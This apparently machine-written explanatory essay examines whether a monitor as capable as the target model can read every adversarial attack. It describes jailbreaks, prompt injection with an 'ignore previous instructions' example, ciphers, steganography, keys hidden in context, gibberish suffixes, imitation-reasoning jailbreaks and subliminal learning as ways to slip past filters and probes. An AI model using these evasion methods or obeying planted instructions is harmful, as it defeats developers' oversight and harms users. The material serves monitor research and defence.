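# Must an attack on an AI be readable to a monitor? Comprehensibility as a limit on adversarial attacks

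## What is an attack on a language model, and what does a monitor see?

An adversarial attack on a language model is an input, usually text but sometimes images or sound, that an attacker prepares to make the model (the target) act against the wishes of its developer or user. A monitor is a system that reads the target's inputs, outputs or internal states and flags or blocks the harmful ones. An attack works only if the target extracts some information from the input, which raises the question of whether an equally capable monitor could extract the same information from the same input. The answer depends on what the target and the monitor each receive and what each can do with it.

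### From tokens to a response

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. Its context is the set of tokens it currently has as input: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, and any documents or web pages that software has fetched for it. The model uses the context to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one according to those probabilities, appends it to the context, and runs the model again, repeating this until the response is complete. Most leading models are transformers, a type of neural network whose "attention" mechanism helps it focus on the most relevant parts of the input, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Between input and output, the network produces long lists of intermediate numbers called activations.

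Developers build such a model in stages. In pre-training, they run it on billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the strengths of the connections in its network) whenever its predictions are wrong. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not consistently help or refuse. Post-training then shapes its behaviour through further training on selected examples and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the outputs that people prefer. Safety training is the part of this stage that teaches the model to refuse certain requests. For example, Anthropic trains Claude to refuse requests that involve producing biological or chemical weapons, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), its announcement of a safeguard for Claude models.

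Safety training changes how a model tends to respond to requests, but it does not reliably erase what the model learned in pre-training. A model that refuses a request often still has the knowledge needed to answer it. Because the weights stay fixed while the model is in use, an attacker who can only send the model text has to reach that knowledge through the context.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

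A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse. The attacker is the user. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why jailbreaks succeed. First, a model learns both to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, and a prompt can bring these aims into conflict. Second, safety training may not cover everything the model can read. For example, a model that learned a rare language in pre-training may have seen few refusals in that language. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the same division in its taxonomy of attacks, and describes inputs that exploit gaps in safety training as "comprehensible to the model while evading refusal behavior".

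In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material that the model processes, such as a web page, and the model follows them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example. A recruiter's software uses a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. The candidate never accesses the recruiter's system directly, and the attack harms the recruiter, who is the user.

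Usage of the term "prompt injection" varies. NIST also speaks of "direct" prompt injection, where the user types the overriding instructions, and Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about these attacks, complained that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. The distinction is worth keeping because the two put different demands on a monitor. A jailbreak usually produces a response that would be objectionable no matter who asked for it, whereas the instruction in a prompt injection may be ordinary, such as to approve a CV, and objectionable only because of its source.

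Language models are bad at tracking where a piece of text came from. A database can keep commands and data apart, so that nothing a visitor types into a form runs as a command. A language model has no such boundary. As David C points out, there is only ever the next token. Developers try to supply a boundary with role tags, which mark one stretch of the context as the user's words and another as the output of a tool. But Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) note in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that all of it still reaches the model as a single stream of tokens. They distinguish two ways for a model to resist a planted command. It can recognize that the text came from a web page and therefore has no authority, or it can match the command to attacks it saw in training. Matching fails when the attacker finds a new wording.

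### Where a monitor can stand

A developer who does not trust the target model to refuse on its own can put other systems around it. *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), a set of notes from an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning, describes the standard arrangement. An input filter checks the prompt before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the response before it reaches the user.

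An input filter reads the prompt before the target answers. It can stop an attack before any harmful text exists, but it has to predict from the prompt alone how the target will interpret it. Some input filters are lists of forbidden phrases. David C warns against relying on these, since an attacker can rephrase an instruction in more ways than a list can cover. Other filters are language models trained as classifiers. Even these have trouble when an attacker splits a request into fragments that are harmless on their own and has the target put them together.

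An output filter reads what the target writes, so it catches harmful content however the request was worded. Anthropic's research paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) pairs one with an input filter. The output filter scores the response while the target is still writing it, and the input filter also blocks attempts to get round the output filter. An output filter is weak on its own because a response may mean nothing without its prompt. Suppose a user asks a model to answer "red" for yes and "blue" for no, and then asks whether the museum opens on Mondays. If the model replies "blue", a monitor that reads only the reply can't tell that it means no. Attackers have used the same trick on Anthropic's output filter by having the target replace sensitive names with innocuous ones.

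*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes, as a remedy, an exchange classifier, a monitor that judges a response together with the conversation that produced it. It first assesses the prompt, as an input filter does, and then assesses the response in batches of tokens, still with access to the prompt. It can easily read "blue" because it also has the museum question and the colour rule. It can also spot fragmented requests more easily, because the target often reassembles the pieces in its answer.

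A probe reads no text at all. It is a small classifier that takes the target's activations as its input. In the simplest version, at each token it computes

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*),

where *a* is the list of activations at that token, *w* is a list of weights and *b* a constant, both learned from labelled examples, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result *p* is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. Since the target has to compute its activations anyway, the additional work is tiny. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters, against roughly 8 billion for running a separate small language model as the monitor. A probe also has an unusual vantage point: it begins from whatever the target has already worked out from the text, and need not work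 it out again.

The research organisation FAR.AI tried widely available jailbreaks on leading AI systems for *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It found that some systems resisted the types it tested, while others had many vulnerabilities.

### False positives

Evaluating a monitor requires measuring both the share of attacks it blocks and its false positive rate, which is the share of harmless traffic it wrongly flags. A monitor that blocked every message would stop every attack, but it would be useless because it would also block all harmless traffic.

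Harmless traffic can look alarming. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to "kill" a computer process. Anthropic's written rules for its classifiers allow recipes for mustard but forbid recipes for mustard gas. Some monitors rely heavily on suspicious words. *NotInject* tests for this with harmless prompts that contain words typical of prompt injections. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that one classifier, Granite, wrongly flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three. Another classifier, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none of them.

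Because attacks are rare, even a low false positive rate can make most of a monitor's alarms false. Suppose a service handles a million messages a day, of which 100 are attacks, and its monitor catches all 100 with a false positive rate of 1%. The monitor also flags about 10,000 harmless messages, so roughly 99 of every 100 alarms are false. Real rates differ widely. The variants of one monitor described in *PGuard* (2026) block on average between 3.69% and 5.05% of harmless real-world text queries. Cunningham and colleagues ran their system on live traffic to a Claude model for a month from December 2025, and it flagged 0.05%. Some of those flags may have been correct, so false positives made up at most 0.05% of the traffic. The two systems aren't directly comparable, because the second looks only for help with weapons of mass destruction, but these rates would produce some 40,000 false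 alarms per million messages for the first and at most 500 for the second.

Developers can soften the trade-off. Cunningham and colleagues use a probe to screen all traffic and pass about 5.5% of it to a classifier that needs more compute, so a false alarm at the first stage uses some extra compute but the user never notices. They also train the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens, which keeps a single odd token from getting a whole response flagged. Even with these methods, a rule against unreadable text would block programmers who paste encoded data into their prompts, people who write in rare languages or spell badly, and children who make up codes.

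### Ciphers and hidden messages

A cipher is a rule that turns readable text into coded text and back. One of the simplest is rot13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet and starts again at A after Z. The sentence "The picnic starts at noon" becomes "Gur cvpavp fgnegf ng abba". The alphabet has 26 letters, so applying the rule again restores the original. The key is the information a reader needs to decode a cipher or find a hidden message, and for rot13 it is the number 13. A reader without the key could try all 25 possible shifts, so rot13 is a poor way to protect secrets. NIST still lists it among the transformations that can put a request outside what safety training covers, because the target can read the result but may not have been trained to refuse it.

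A cipher hides what a message says but not that there is a message. Anyone would notice that "Gur cvpavp fgnegf ng abba" looks strange. Steganography hides the message's existence by placing it inside ordinary-looking content. For example, the first letters of the shopping list "nuts, oranges, olives, napkins" spell "noon". The key is the instruction to read the first letters, and a reader without it sees only a shopping list. A monitor that blocks strange-looking text would let the list through. Marinov and Fitzgerald describe an attack of this form, in which an innocuous-looking prompt carries a second meaning.

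The two techniques combine easily. The first letters of apples, bread, butter and apricots spell "abba", and a reader who finds those letters still needs to know to shift each one 13 places in the alphabet to get "noon".

### How target and monitor can differ

Whether a monitor can understand such a message depends first on the information it has. The target may have a key that the monitor lacks, or it may have learned more. A large model can often read languages and codes that a small one cannot. Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 that safety mechanisms should therefore be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A monitor similar to the target would come close to meeting that standard, but NIST cautions that monitors based on language models may fail on the same inputs as the models they watch.

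The target and the monitor may also receive different inputs. The output filter that reads "blue" without the question is one example. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of safeguards that providers had in place as of May 2026, describes another on Google's cloud platform, where a classifier for child abuse images checks the images that users send to Claude models but not text or anything the models produce. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) tested two text-only monitors on 300 inputs sent through a channel they could not read: 100 harmful, 100 harmless but deliberately tricky, and 100 plainly innocent. The monitors blocked none of them, though both could tell harmful from harmless when the same kinds of material came as text.

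The last difference is computing power. A monitor has to check every message, and a provider won't want to pay for a second model as large as the first. Marinov and Fitzgerald represent this gap by allowing the target *t* steps and the filter only *t*^ε, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If ε is one half and the target takes a million steps, the filter gets a thousand. The gap can widen when the target writes out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers, because it can then work on a puzzle for a long time while the monitor has to decide quickly. A monitor may therefore have the whole prompt, and even know the rule for decoding it, but not have enough time to decode it.

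A matched monitor has none of these handicaps and equals the target in input, knowledge, computing power and reading skill. The comprehensibility argument is the claim that a matched monitor can also read whatever an attack conveys to the target.

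## Why should a monitor be able to read what the target can read?

The comprehensibility argument rests on four premises:

1. The attack works through content that the target extracts from its input.
2. The monitor receives the same input as the target.
3. The monitor decodes that input at least as well as the target does, with the same keys and the same computing power.
4. Reading the content is enough to judge it, and the system acts on the judgement.

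If all four are true of every attack, no attack can both influence the target and get past the monitor. If they are true of most attacks, successful ones should be rare.

Suppose a museum runs a treasure hunt and instructs its chatbot never to reveal where the prize is. A visitor asks where it is, writing the question in rot13, which shifts each letter by 13 places. The chatbot can give the location away only if it can decode the question. If it can't, it will reply that it doesn't understand, and the location stays secret. The monitor receives the same message and can also undo the shift, so it finds the forbidden request and blocks it.

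Each premise can fail while the others hold. A string of characters might disturb the chatbot without meaning anything, leaving nothing to decode. An output filter that receives only the word "blue" lacks the colour rule needed to interpret it. A small monitor may be unable to decode rot13. The planted instruction to approve a CV is easy to read, but a monitor can't determine whether it is an attack without being told whether the recruiter or the candidate wrote it.

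### Measuring what a reader gets from a message

The premise about decoding compares two readers, so it needs a measure of how much information a particular reader can extract from a message. The standard measure, Claude Shannon's mutual information, doesn't account for the computation this takes. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, since anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they may be useless to a real interceptor, whose computing power is limited.

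Their alternative starts from a set *V* of prediction methods that the reader is able to use. Each method takes a message *Z*, or no message at all, and returns a probability for every possible value of *Y*, the thing the reader wants to know. The penalty for a prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true answer, so confident mistakes are expensive. Let *H*(*V*; *Z*) be the lowest average penalty that the methods in *V* can achieve with the message, and *H*(*V*; ∅) the lowest they can achieve without it. The usable information in the message is the difference:

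*I*(*V*) = *H*(*V*; ∅) − *H*(*V*; *Z*).

Xu and colleagues put one condition, which they call optional ignorance, on *V*. A reader must be able to ignore a message and still make any prediction it could have made after seeing it. This guarantees that usable information is never negative. If *V* contains every possible method, the formula reduces to Shannon's. With a more realistic *V*, decrypting a message increases its usable information, whereas in Shannon's theory no processing of a message can add information.

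Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, replace the logarithmic penalty with any score one likes. They argue that the probabilities different language models give are hard to compare, and that people who oversee models usually care about something else, such as accuracy. In their version a reader has a set *V* of decoders. A decoder *d* turns the message *Z*, together with any other context *X*, into an answer, and *u* is the score for that answer when the truth is *Y*. The reader's best expected score is

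*U*(*V*; *Z*) = sup E[*u*(*Y*, *d*(*X*, *Z*))], over all *d* in *V*.

E stands for the average over cases, and sup (the supremum) for the highest value the decoders reach or come arbitrarily close to. *U*(*V*; ∅) is the best score without the message, and usable information is *U*(*V*; *Z*) − *U*(*V*; ∅). A French text has no usable information for readers who know only English, however much information it contains in Shannon's sense. Anwar and colleagues compare readers with and without a key, and call the difference the steganographic gap.

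In the museum, suppose a scrambled message is equally likely to be any of four requests: the opening hours, the ticket price, the way to the café or the location of the prize. A reader who can't decode it picks the right request 25% of the time, while one who can usually decode it is right 95% of the time. Scored by accuracy, the message has 70 percentage points of usable information for the second reader and none for the first. On the logarithmic scale, the second reader's penalty for guessing is 2 bits. If it gives its decoded answer a probability of 95% and splits the rest evenly among the other three requests, the average penalty falls to about 0.37 bits, so the message has about 1.63 bits of usable information.

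### The inclusion proof

Call the target's decoders *T* and the monitor's *M*, and suppose that *M* contains everything in *T*. Pick any decoder in *T*. It is also in *M*, so the monitor's best score is at least as high as the score of this decoder. The same goes for every other decoder in *T*, and therefore:

if *T* ⊆ *M*, then *U*(*M*; *Z*) ≥ *U*(*T*; *Z*).

If the chatbot can name the visitor's request 95% of the time, a monitor that has all the chatbot's decoders can do so at least as often. This follows almost directly from the assumption that the monitor has those decoders. An exact copy of the target meets that assumption if it gets the same input and the same time to process it. For a smaller model, or one from another developer, somebody has to show that *M* contains *T*.

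The inequality also assumes that both readers answer the same question. In practice, the chatbot works out what the visitor wants, while the monitor has to decide whether the museum allows it. So *M* has to contain decoders that also check the decoded request against the rule.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes errors of reading from errors of judgement in monitors that read a target's chain of thought to predict some property of its output. The information gap measures how badly the monitor predicts the target's output from the text. The elicitation error measures how badly it judges an output it already knows. If the two errors add up to ε, the monitor's accuracy is at most √(2ε) below an ideal monitor's, so a total of 0.005 keeps it within 10 percentage points. Using the target model itself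 to predict the output reduces the information gap to zero but does not reduce the elicitation error. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem with current models. Many known failures are of this kind, such as monitors that accept a misleading rationalisation they can read well.

### Best scores, gains and actual monitors

A stronger reader's best score can't be lower than a weaker reader's, but it can gain less from the message. Suppose the visitor's earlier remarks contain hints that the monitor picks up and the chatbot misses. Without the message, the chatbot would still guess the request 25% of the time, and the monitor 40%. With the message, both reach 95%. The usable information is then 70 points for the chatbot and only 55 for the monitor, although the monitor guesses at least as well in both cases. Xu and colleagues therefore prove their version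 of the inequality for the penalties with and without the message, not for the difference between them. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues found the same effect in experiments. A model with 3 billion parameters gained more from legible reasoning than a 14-billion-parameter model of the same family did, because it was worse at the questions to begin with. To find out whether a monitor has missed something, one should therefore compare scores rather than gains.

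A more serious difficulty is that a monitor may not use a good decoder even when it has one available. The supremum picks out the best decoder in *M*, but an actual monitor has to settle on one. For a language model, each way of prompting it amounts to a different decoder. An attacker can try prompts until one gets the target to decode a message, but the developer has to choose the monitor's instructions before the message arrives. In one test by Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, a model had to accept or reject loan applications from summaries in an unfamiliar style, and it was right 47.8% of the time. The model already had a better decoder available, since its accuracy rose to 65.2% when it was told to rewrite each summary in its own style first.

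The scores are also averages over many messages, and an attacker may need only one to get through. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), which applies usable information to text that machines read, uses a version of the measure for single messages. This version can be negative, which means the reader would have done better to ignore the message. So a monitor with a higher average than the target can still misread some messages that the target reads correctly. One way to avoid this is to have the monitor run the target's own decoder on every message, so that it has the target's reading before it makes a judgement.

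### Naming a request and judging it

The amount of usable information depends on the question. A monitor in the museum only has to say whether the museum forbids the visitor's request, not which request it is. Three of the four requests are harmless, so a monitor that always answers "allowed" is right 75% of the time without reading anything. Suppose that the reader who decodes with 95% accuracy is equally likely, when wrong, to name any of the other three requests. Its accuracy on the new question is then 97.5%, because confusing two harmless requests, such as the café and the ticket price, no longer matters.

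| Question and score | Without the message | With the message | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which request is it? (accuracy) | 25% | 95% | 70 points |
| Is it forbidden? (accuracy) | 75% | 97.5% | 22.5 points |
| Is it forbidden? (average of the share of forbidden requests blocked and the share of harmless ones allowed) | 50% | 96.7% | 46.7 points |

Accuracy is a poor measure of a monitor when attacks are rare. If 100 messages in a million are attacks, a monitor that lets everything through is 99.99% accurate, and perfect reading could raise that by at most 0.01 percentage points. Counting missed attacks and false alarms separately, as in the last row, avoids this problem.

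A monitor also may not need to decode the whole message. Suppose that only the forbidden request contains the word "prize", and that a monitor knows nothing of rot13 except that "cevmr" means "prize". It would identify the visitor's exact request only half the time, because it would have to guess among the three harmless ones. But it could always tell whether the request was forbidden, which is what matters to the museum. The four premises are sufficient to stop an attack, but a monitor that reads less well than the target may still stop some attacks.

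A test can also make a monitor seem better at reading a text than it is. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues scrambled written solutions to maths problems with rot13, which leaves digits unchanged. A model could still extract the answers from the numbers, but it was much worse at detecting remarks about being in a test. A developer who checked only whether the model could extract the answers would conclude that it could read the text.

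### Where the idea comes from

The premises come from several papers, each arguing for only part of the whole. In 2023 Wei and colleagues used "mismatched generalization" to describe what happens when a model can read more than its safety training covers. Their main example is Base64, a standard way of writing data in letters, digits and a few symbols, which turns "noon" into "bm9vbg==".

Wei and colleagues tested this on 32 requests that the models' developers considered unsafe. When the requests were worded plainly, GPT-4 complied with 3% and Claude v1.3 with none. When an attack encoded both the request and the answer in Base64, GPT-4 complied with 34% and Claude with 38%. Under the same attack, OpenAI's less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3%, and 91% of its responses were unclear. Wei and colleagues attributed this to its inability to understand the encoding.

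This comparison supports the argument in two ways. The attack mostly failed on a model that couldn't read it, as we would expect if attacks work through content. And a monitor that can't read Base64 would find nothing to flag if it guarded GPT-4. Wei and colleagues make this second point themselves, and it underlies their call for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. They also expected the problem to grow. GPT-4 couldn't reliably follow instructions in rot13, but they thought GPT-5 might be able to, so each new model could understand new kinds of input that its safeguards didn't cover.

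A monitor must be at least as capable as the target, or it will miss some attacks. According to the comprehensibility argument, equal capability is also sufficient to catch every attack. Wei and colleagues don't go that far. They anticipated an arms race in which models would help to create attacks on their own safety mechanisms, so an equally capable safeguard might still fail.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can Defend Themselves Against Jailbreaking in a Practical Manner*, came closer to the converse. They argued that every jailbreak must at some point put the harmful request into the prompt, where existing models can recognise it. They checked this by hand on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with one example from each of three families of jailbreak. One example was a request in Spanish that could get GPT-3.5 to comply. When asked to look for a harmful request, GPT-3.5 recognised it, so the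 model could detect as a monitor an attack that worked on it as a target, as their argument would lead one to expect. *SelfDefend* (2024) developed the idea into a system that runs a second model alongside the target to check each query.

Three hand-picked jailbreaks are weak evidence for a claim about all jailbreaks, and Wu and colleagues exclude attacks made only of images or sounds. Their premise is also stronger than the argument needs. If an attacker splits a request into fragments, it may not appear whole anywhere in the prompt, but a matched monitor can put the fragments together if the target can.

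Later work put more weight on meaning. Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025), describe the underlying failure as safety not carrying over between inputs that mean the same thing. They found attacks that spread a request over several turns or images, or translated it. A safeguard that judged only meaning would treat equivalent inputs alike, so the success of these attacks suggests that safety training partly depends on an input's form. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still finds mismatched generalization when it tests combinations of techniques that a model can resist individually.

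### Attackers who share no secret with the target

The argument is strongest against an outsider who can only send text to the target. A cipher hides a message from a matched monitor only if the intended reader has a key that the monitor lacks. Two AI systems that trained together might have developed a private code, and so might a model that writes notes to itself. An outsider has no such history with the target and can't change its weights, so any key must come from the target's training or from the context. A monitor that is a copy of the target and receives the same context therefore has the key too.

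Better encryption doesn't help such an attacker. The strongest cipher, the one-time pad, combines a message with a random key of the same length. Without the key, the result reveals nothing about the message's content, even to a reader with unlimited computing power. If the museum visitor encrypts a request this way and keeps the key secret, neither the monitor nor the chatbot can read it. If the visitor puts the key in the prompt, both can decode the request.

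In their formal work, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues assume that two readers have "matched public capability", meaning that they do equally well on everything that doesn't depend on a secret key or on the content it protects. With an outside attacker there is no secret key, so this amounts to assuming that the monitor decodes as well as the target. The assumption is demanding because it also covers computing power, and the proofs about filters weaker than the model rely on a gap in computing power.

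An outsider may also share a secret with the target, for example by slipping material into its training data that teaches it a private code. A copy of the target would have learned the code too, but an equally capable monitor from another developer would not.

Another way is to use context that the monitor doesn't receive. Suppose the chatbot can look up the visitor's ticket number and the monitor can't. To convey a yes or a no, the visitor sends the true answer if the number is even and the opposite if it is odd. The chatbot can recover the answer with certainty. If odd and even numbers are equally common, the monitor learns nothing about the true answer from the word "yes", however capable it is. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues use the same construction, with encryption added, to prove that a message can contain no usable hidden information when an auditor tests it without some piece of context,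 yet become useful to its intended reader once that context is present. "The same input" therefore has to cover everything the target can consult, including stored memories, search results and any files it opens.

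## Can an attack work without readable meaning?

A question in rot13 affects the target only once the target decodes it, so it works through its meaning. Other inputs change a model's behavior even though a person can find no meaning in them. If a model as capable as the target can't find any either, the comprehensibility argument has a gap, because these inputs contain no message for a monitor to read.

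### Patterns that people cannot see

Researchers first met this problem in image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. An attacker can alter a photograph of a cat so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the classifier labels it a dog. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that these altered pictures, called "adversarial examples", work because classifiers use real patterns in pictures that people don't notice. Many researchers had treated them as malfunctions.

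They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number. With two categories, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is above zero, so its sign tends to agree with the label. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the most damaging small change to every image. A non-robust feature is useful but not robust. For example, the shape of a cat's ears might be a robust feature, and a faint texture that happens to appear with cats would be a non-robust one.

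To test whether such features carry information, Ilyas and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, and chose a new category for each picture at random. They altered the picture slightly until a classifier assigned it to the new category, then gave it that label. To a person, the resulting pictures look mislabelled, but a new classifier trained on them correctly classified 63.3% of unaltered pictures, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, every picture in a given category received the same wrong label, so its visible features pointed to the wrong answer. A classifier trained on those pictures still classified 43.7% of unaltered pictures correctly.

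The second classifier had learned from the altered pixels, so they contained information it could use, even though people couldn't make sense of them. In the argument about monitors, "readable" therefore has to mean readable to the monitor, because a neural network may be able to read an attack that a human moderator can't.

This explanation doesn't cover every adversarial image. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes it entirely, arguing that a network should be able to learn good general representations of images from real features alone. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that there might be other causes, since another researcher, Nakkiran, had built adversarial images from which a new classifier could learn nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots in one particular set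 of weights. Such a bug affects the network without having any content, so a monitor with different weights would have nothing to read.

### Strings that look like gibberish

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues used an algorithm to search for strings of tokens that, when added to a request, would make a chatbot comply instead of refusing. The strings mostly looked like gibberish. A single string could work for many requests, and some also worked on models not used in the search. This suggests that the strings exploited something the models had in common, but it doesn't show that the strings meant anything.

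Harmless prompts make this easier to study. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, started from ordinary sentences and searched for strings with the same effect. They sampled continuations *d*₁, …, *d*ₙ that the model wrote after the original prompt *p*\*, and looked for a replacement *p* that minimised

(1/*n*) Σ [log *P*(*d*ᵢ | *p*\*) − log *P*(*d*ᵢ | *p*)].

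*P* is the probability the model gives a continuation, and the sum is zero if the two prompts have exactly the same effect. The formula does not require the replacement to make sense, but the replacement for a request to make up a web address for a book site contained "books" and "URL" among the nonsense. When Melamed and colleagues removed tokens one at a time, they found that a single token, often a punctuation mark, had much more effect than the rest.

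Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested for content directly. They searched for garbled strings from which two small models could reconstruct a given sentence. They then gave the strings to other models, along with questions in plain English. Some questions were about invented facts, which no model could have known from its training, and others were simple maths problems. As a baseline, they used the original words in a shuffled order with special characters inserted. GPT-4o, which had played no part in the search, scored as follows:

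| Text given to GPT-4o | Invented facts | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 98% | 95% |
| Garbled string from the search | 88% | 53% |
| Shuffled words | 61% | 25% |

A string can be gibberish to people and still convey most of the plain sentence's meaning to a model. GPT-4o had no key and no previous exposure to the two small models, so it is a good stand-in for a monitor from another developer.

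This is limited evidence about attacks, because Duan and colleagues selected strings for being translatable, whereas an attacker selects them for their effect. The strings also kept many of the original words, and the results were much worse when the researchers excluded those words from the search. The models did not always understand a string on its own, either. In one model, the internal representation of the garbled text moved sharply towards that of the plain text only when the related question arrived. A monitor that receives the string without the question may therefore understand less of it than the target does.

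### Spotting a string without understanding it

A monitor may not need to understand gibberish in order to block it. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*ᵢ),

where *n* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token *i* after reading the ones before it. If the model gave every token a probability of one tenth, the perplexity would be 10. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) measured it for documents optimised to stop a question-answering system from answering. They averaged 290.64, against 15.93 for normal documents.

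Melamed and colleagues found other statistical signs that distinguish optimised prompts from natural ones. Their optimised prompts contained more tokens that were rare in the training data, and the token frequencies were more even. On a scale where 1 means that every token is equally common, the optimised prompts for one model scored 0.90, against 0.71 for the natural originals. Simple classifiers could also distinguish the two kinds of prompt using a few of the model's activations, although both kinds led to similar outputs.

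But strangeness is an imperfect signal of an attack. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that code, web addresses and mathematics also tend to have high perplexity, so a perplexity filter may block many harmless inputs. An attacker can also search for strings that are both effective and fluent. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) found that requiring fluency made the attack less successful, but that an attacker with access to the model's weights could almost always get past a simple perplexity filter. A filter that checked short stretches of text was harder to get past.

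Fluent text can also steer a model in ways that its meaning doesn't explain. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) had one model write instructions about tone, ritual, persona and the like, and rejected any that used the vocabulary of the task. They kept the instructions that worked best, had the model vary them, and repeated this for three rounds. Some of the resulting prompts raised scores on ordinary tests. Others made models pick the first answer in a list, or give an even or prime number, without asking them to, and usually worked better than a direct command.

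A careful reader might still have guessed some of the effects, because Batorski and colleagues had asked for themes of primacy in the prompts that favoured the first answer and themes of misdirection in those that produced wrong answers. But they found that the effects depended heavily on the model and test. Another model might understand every word of such a prompt and still be unable to predict its effect on the target.

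### The same meaning in a different style

Ye and colleagues' study of role confusion provides the clearest evidence that form matters. A model tends to act on the conclusions of its own chain of thought. The researchers added text to the user's message that imitated this reasoning and argued for complying with a harmful request. They tested 313 requests on six OpenAI models. The models complied at most 4% of the time when asked directly or with standard jailbreaks, and about 60% of the time with the imitation reasoning.

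Absurd justifications worked almost as often as plausible ones (60% versus 63% of the time). Ye and colleagues then had a second model rewrite each imitation in ordinary prose, keeping the argument but removing phrasing typical of the target's own reasoning. Average success fell from 61% to 10%, even though, according to a blog version of the paper, the two texts mean the same thing to a human reader.

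Tests of single features on one of the models, gpt-oss-20b, make it less likely that the rewriting weakened the argument by accident. Changing only the sentence structure reduced the success rate from 61% to 26%, and replacing one common two-word phrase reduced it to 42%. Changing the pronouns had little effect.

Ye and colleagues also trained probes to tell from the models' activations which source a passage was marked as coming from. They used neutral web text and gave identical passages different marks, so the probes could learn only how the marks affected the activations, not how each source tends to write. When applied to the attacks, the probes still gave the imitation reasoning an average probability of 79% of being the model's own, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning. They gave the rewritten version 29%. Among the 626 attacks, those with the lowest probabilities succeeded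 9% of the time, and those with the highest succeeded 90% of the time.

The two versions had the same content, so content alone can't explain the difference in success, and the premise that attacks work through content is incomplete. The attack still needs content, because a model has to understand a request before it can fulfil it. But the style determines whether the model treats the accompanying text as someone else's claim or as its own conclusion.

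This weakens the argument less than it may seem to. The harmful request is in plain language in both versions, so a monitor can read it even if it doesn't notice the style. The monitor only has to judge the request without being swayed by the text around it, though a copy of the target might be swayed in the same way. The problem is more serious for prompt injections, because the style may be what gives an otherwise harmless instruction its authority. In that case, a monitor that summarises the message before judging it would discard the style that makes the attack work.

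### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, looks like an even stronger counterexample. It works as follows:

1. A developer instructs a model, the teacher, to love a certain animal, such as cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of random-looking numbers, and the developer discards every answer that contains anything else.
3. The developer trains a second model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student starts out as the same model as the teacher but never sees the instruction about cats.
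4. Asked for its favourite animal, the student now tends to name the teacher's.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports the result for Qwen2.5-7B. Before training, the model named the cat in 3.1% of its answers. The rate was 2.9% after training on numbers from a teacher with no special preference, but 91.1% after training on numbers from the cat-loving teacher.

Follow-up studies differ on how general the effect is. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that it worked in only one of four models, and that it failed for opinions that take a whole phrase to express, such as the view that AI is superior to humans. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found it even in Pythia-160M, a base model with 160 million parameters.

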